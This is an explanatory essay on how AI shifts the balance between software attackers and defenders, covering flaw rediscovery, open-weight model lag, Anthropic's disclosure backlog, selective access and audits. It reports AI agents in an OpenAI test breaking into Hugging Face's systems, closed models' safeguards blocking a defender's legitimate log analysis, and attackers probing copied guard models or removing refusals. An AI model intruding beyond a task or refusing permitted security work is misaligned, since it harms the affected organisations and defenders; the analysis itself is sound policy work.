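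Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often different people find the same flaw in ordinary software. In *Taking Stock*, they examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws reported more than once |
|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All software in the study | 12.7% |

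An earlier count, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, put the rate of repeat discovery at just under 8 per cent. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw, in a program that encrypts internet traffic, went unnoticed for about three years before a Google employee and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Such coincidences suggest that people searching for flaws sometimes look in the same places, perhaps because of a new tool or a recent discovery.

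In most cases, however, a flaw had only one known finder, so an attacker who keeps a flaw secret can often rely on it for a long time. According to Defense Daily, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined over 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between their private discovery and public disclosure.

The slides for a joint presentation by RAND and Herr and colleagues give two possible explanations for the low overlap between the flaws that different searchers find. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely pick the same one, in which case repairing one protects users only a little. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few people find any given one. Which explanation is right affects whether the list of flaws can ever be finished.

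Researchers can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings, much as biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 13 of these are the same, then each team has found about 13 per cent of the total, so there are about 770 in all. The teams have found 187 between them, which leaves more than 580. Even this may be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easier flaws. Real counts also include only reported flaws, so they miss the ones attackers keep to themselves, and when a company repairs a flaw quickly, others have little time to find it.

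These figures also come from a time when people did most of the searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour defenders. This seems likely if the engineers and the gang use the same model. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, and agents in OpenAI's July test independently came up with the same ideas. But those observations concern exam answers and message boards, and they don't measure what share of the flaws an attacker finds would also be found by a defender with the same model.

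In attacks on models, however, Nasr and colleagues found that the human participants in their competition broke systems that their automated search could not. A defender who had relied on the automated search would have thought some of these systems safer than they were. The gang can also deliberately search differently from the engineers. It will find little if it reruns their search on the repaired guard, so it has good reason to change the search program or hire somebody with unusual ideas. The bank would also do well to search in several ways instead of running one program for ten times as long.

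### One success and one mistake

Even if attackers and defenders find the same flaws, they need to do different things with them. Lohn collects nine arguments that computer security favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Some attacks need only one success, but many require the attacker to get through every defence, and a mistake at any stage may expose them.

Someone who wants a forbidden recipe from a chatbot needs only one good answer, and doesn't care if the developer closes the account an hour later. The Heartbleed flaw was nearly as simple to exploit. Many websites let visitors connect directly to servers that also held other people's private data, so attackers needed only this flaw to reach that data.

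Other attacks need several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, used four flaws in Windows that nobody outside the operation was supposed to know about. In the ten-flaw model with *x* at 0.5, an attacker who needs four flaws that the defender has missed succeeds about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for one who needs a single flaw. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, an article in *International Security*, uses a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to dispute the common claim that computer networks favour attackers.

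A thief who copies a model's weights slowly enough to stay under a cap on outgoing data must also avoid detection throughout the theft, which takes 250 days in the earlier example. If the security team has a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has only about an 8 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. A better search for flaws lets the thief break in sooner but doesn't shorten the time needed to copy the weights.

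An attacker who breaks into a victim's machines may not be able to use the same model there as the defenders. Lohn notes that defenders can put as much computing power as they can afford next to the data they protect, and so can have a large model examine a gigabyte of software for flaws. The attacker would have to run the model on the victim's machines or send the gigabyte out, and either might set off an alarm. Defenders lose this advantage for any work the attacker can do on their own machines, including searching published software for flaws and practising on a downloaded guard model.

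A copy of the guard doesn't show the attacker who is watching, either. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but then everybody knows where it is, while the camera can record many trespassers without being discovered. Filters and refusal training are like the pit, and an attacker with a copy can find them without touching the bank's system. Swire suggests filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, which the bank can do by changing its filters. The bank's logs and alarms are more like the camera. Even if the bank uses a public guard, it can keep secret which messages a human will read after they pass the guard.

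## Lead time: how long defenders hold an advantage alone

A developer that has just finished training a model is the only one that has it. For a while, it can test the model, use it to search other people's software and warn the owners about any flaws it finds, while attackers have only older tools. This lead time could spare defenders the bad first day in Anderson's model, when everybody has a faster tool but nobody has yet used it to repair anything. Under Anderson's assumptions, a hundred instances could catch up in less than four days, so a month's lead would be more than enough, but only if somebody repaired each flaw as soon as it was found.

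Suppose a defender needs *f* days to find a flaw, *r* days to check, report and repair it, and *s* days to get the repair onto users' machines. If attackers obtain an equally good model after *L* days and find the same flaw at once, they can exploit it for

*f* + *r* + *s* − *L*

days, or not at all if the result is negative. Say the bank relies on a program that volunteers maintain, and a developer starts searching it 120 days before attackers have an equal model. Finding the flaw takes 30 days, checking and reporting it another 30, writing the repair 14, and the bank installs it 45 days later. That makes 119 days, with one to spare. If the volunteers need 90 days instead of 14, the total is 195 days and the bank is exposed for 75. Even an instant search would save only 30 of them.

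### How far open-weight models trail

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, so defenders' lead over many attackers ends when those attackers can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index and calculates how long ago closed models first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. This lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI puts the difference at 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

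UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. UK AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, compared overall ability and placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

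| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Computer security | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

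UK AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so defenders may not have the same four to seven months in biology. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability UK AISI had seen, and it doesn't claim that open-weight models will match those gains as quickly as earlier ones. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that this caution was sensible. The open-weight model Epoch rated best, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out in August and matched the closed models of roughly January or February, before the April gains.

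The lag is measured from one release to the next, but developers have their models before release. According to the May version of an Anthropic dashboard (2026), the company began searching for flaws with an early version of Mythos Preview in February, about two months before it announced the model. Those two months are part of the defenders' lead but are not included in the figures above.

Attackers can also shorten the defenders' lead by stealing a closed model's weights or jailbreaking it, since they then don't have to wait for an open-weight model. Distillation may also help competitors catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

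Attackers who wait may also pay less. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was less capable.

### Finding is faster than fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to its unreleased model Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

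Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and are often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. Maintainers customarily have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, and much of that time still remained. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Many are also overloaded, partly by worthless AI-written reports from other people, so several asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. If, as seems likely, that average includes only flaws already patched, the typical wait is longer.

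Anthropic (2026) updated its dashboard on 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and patches, so the May and November figures can be compared. These counts include flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
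| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day but patches by only 3 a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if no more arrived. The 90-day custom no longer explains much of this backlog, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of them were surely false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 without checking them first, and others were duplicates. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding many duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

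Outsiders have complained about these numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost nothing and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a reason to hold details back, since a published list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It has tried to answer the objection by publishing a hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company hasn't altered the finding.

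The totals may still be wrong. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed records behind it. He works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. So the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than Anthropic's early figures implied. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

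Companies that repair their own programs move much faster. Business customers of a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers fixing their own code rather than depending on volunteers. Lead time is therefore worth most to an organisation that can find flaws, repair them and install the fixes itself, and least to one that waits for others, like the bank in the example.

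### The fix as a clue

A flaw stays open on each machine until its owner installs the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations that neglect such work "trailing-edge", and cites a British government survey to show how common they are. Only 40 per cent of the businesses surveyed required a second factor for logging in. Only 32 per cent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and some of those may not have followed it.

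Publishing a fix can also end the defenders' lead on that flaw. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see roughly where the mistake was, so an attacker no longer has to search the whole program. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the updates.

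*L* can be almost zero for a flaw whose repair is public, however far open-weight models trail in general. An attacker can exploit the flaw even with a model that would never have found it. Most of Mozilla's users will get the update automatically once Mozilla ships it. But if a company takes two months to install an update, attackers learn more ways to break into its machines as defenders find and fix more flaws elsewhere. Maintainers still have reason to fix flaws, since attackers would find some of them anyway, but they can shorten the gap between writing a repair and delivering it, and the bank can install it the same day.

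### Choosing who gets the model first

Project Glasswing is an example of selective access, in which a developer lets chosen defenders use a model it keeps from everyone else. The argument for it is that partners gain lead time, because they can start repairing flaws before attackers can start searching for them. Partners maintain software that billions of people use, so each repair also protects many other organisations. Anthropic also argued in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register to use their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

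The partners already had good security teams. Small hospitals need the help more, but it would be hard for Anthropic to check thousands of them, and most have nobody who could act on 200 reports. A small hospital benefits when Cisco or Microsoft repairs a product it uses, but that doesn't help with the old appointment program a former employee wrote, which no partner has reason to look at. In a later post, Anthropic promised wider access and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Given the backlog, that seems a better use of the remaining lead than finding another 10,000 flaws.

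It is also unclear who should decide which defenders get access. A private company now decides which banks worldwide get the best available protection, and some applicants may compete with it or its investors. Governments can overrule the company. SC Media reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to Mythos and Fable, a related public model with strict safeguards against hacking. A foreign bank that had built its defences around either model would have had to find a replacement at short notice.

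Every additional partner also gives attackers another way in, as every extra copy of the weights does. If each partner's account has a 1 per cent chance of being misused in a year, the chance that at least one is misused that year is about 39 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. Misuse of an account does less damage than theft of the weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices. Anthropic was slow to notice the contractors who had a key to Mythos Preview. Partners also hold lists of their own unrepaired flaws, which an intruder could use without any model.

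### What auditors could do with the time

Outside auditors also need part of the lead time. If they first see a model on release day, their findings come too late to influence the decision to release it. This matters most for an open-weight model, which the developer can't repair or withdraw once the weights are public.

The case for deeper access is that some faults do not show in a model's answers. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. An auditor with the weights could also check the developer's tests of what the model does when its refusals are removed. Access to the developer's records would let an auditor replay real sessions to find behaviour that a fresh test would miss.

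The main objection is that an extra copy could be stolen. RAND's interface for running experiments would avoid most of that risk but would give the auditor less freedom. Even then, the developer decides how much an auditor may see and publish, as OpenAI did with METR, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften any criticism.

Even with more access, an audit couldn't guarantee that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. An audit that finds danger can therefore justify delaying a release, but a clean result gives only limited support for going ahead.

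### When closed models refused to help

Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model in July 2026, after the agents from OpenAI's test broke into its systems. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents they were. An AI-based monitoring system had helped flag the break-in. The security team then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, and wanted AI agents to read it.

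The team first sent the log to leading closed models, but it was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's post doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen login details left the company. With GLM-5.2, it took hours instead of the usual days to work out the sequence of events, which login details were stolen and which actions were decoys. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives the same account of the refusals and the switch.

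The attackers did not face this obstacle, because OpenAI was running its agents without the usual filters. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. For those few days, the safeguards on closed models hindered only the defender, which shows that restricting models does not always favour defence.

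The episode doesn't show that restriction usually favours attack, and Hugging Face itself writes that it is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The providers blocked the request because of its contents, and an investigator's log contains the same commands that an attacker would type. A provider that knows who is asking has less need to judge the contents. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had described in May, lifts certain safeguards for security professionals it has checked. If Hugging Face had arranged something similar in advance, a closed model might have done the job, though the login details would then have left Hugging Face's own systems.

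Defenders have to set up such an arrangement before an attack, since they won't want to apply for one while it is under way. Hugging Face likewise advises them to have a capable model of their own checked and ready. Krell, a security practitioner, had a similar experience. He told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work. This put him several months of progress behind an attacker with unrestricted access.

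Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to analyze the log itself, because it had its own processors and staff whose job is running models. A hospital would probably have had to hire someone to do it.

### Two weeks' notice

A month later, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August. Z.ai's own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected".

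Two weeks is also the average time maintainers needed to patch one serious flaw reported by Anthropic, which leaves users no time to install the patch. According to the news site news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and had disclosed 53 of them when the company announced that it would release the weights in two weeks. If those numbers are right, Z.ai gave everybody a tool that had already found more than 2,000 flaws, most of which could probably still be exploited. An attacker would have to find them again, but would know that the tool could do it. The delay gave outside partners a chance to test the model, but it was far too short for repairing the software.

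The argument for releasing such models anyway is that defenders outside the selected group can use them immediately, without permission. They can study the model, adapt it to their own systems and keep their data at home, and no provider can change or retire it. After the Hugging Face incident, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also argued against restrictions, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Once anyone can download a model that will do a task, a closed model's refusal hardly slows attackers, but it still hinders customers who depend on that model. Sacks also accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and they do have a commercial interest in restrictions.

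The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release can't be undone. A developer that has waited too long can still publish the next day, but one that publishes too early can't stop others from removing the safeguards. Release also ends defenders' lead over all attackers at once, including those who could never have built or stolen such a model. The slowest organisations will need months to react, if they react at all.

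How much time a defender needs depends on the job. Hugging Face could read its log within hours and act on the results without waiting for anyone, so an open model helped it immediately. Repairing a flaw in a program that millions of people use requires researchers, maintainers and administrators to act in turn, while an attacker with the same open model needs to find only one machine that nobody has updated. Sacks's argument is strong for reading logs, which GLM-5.2 already did well enough in July. It is much weaker for finding and exploiting flaws at the level of the best closed models, where a restriction still gives maintainers several months to work through their backlog.
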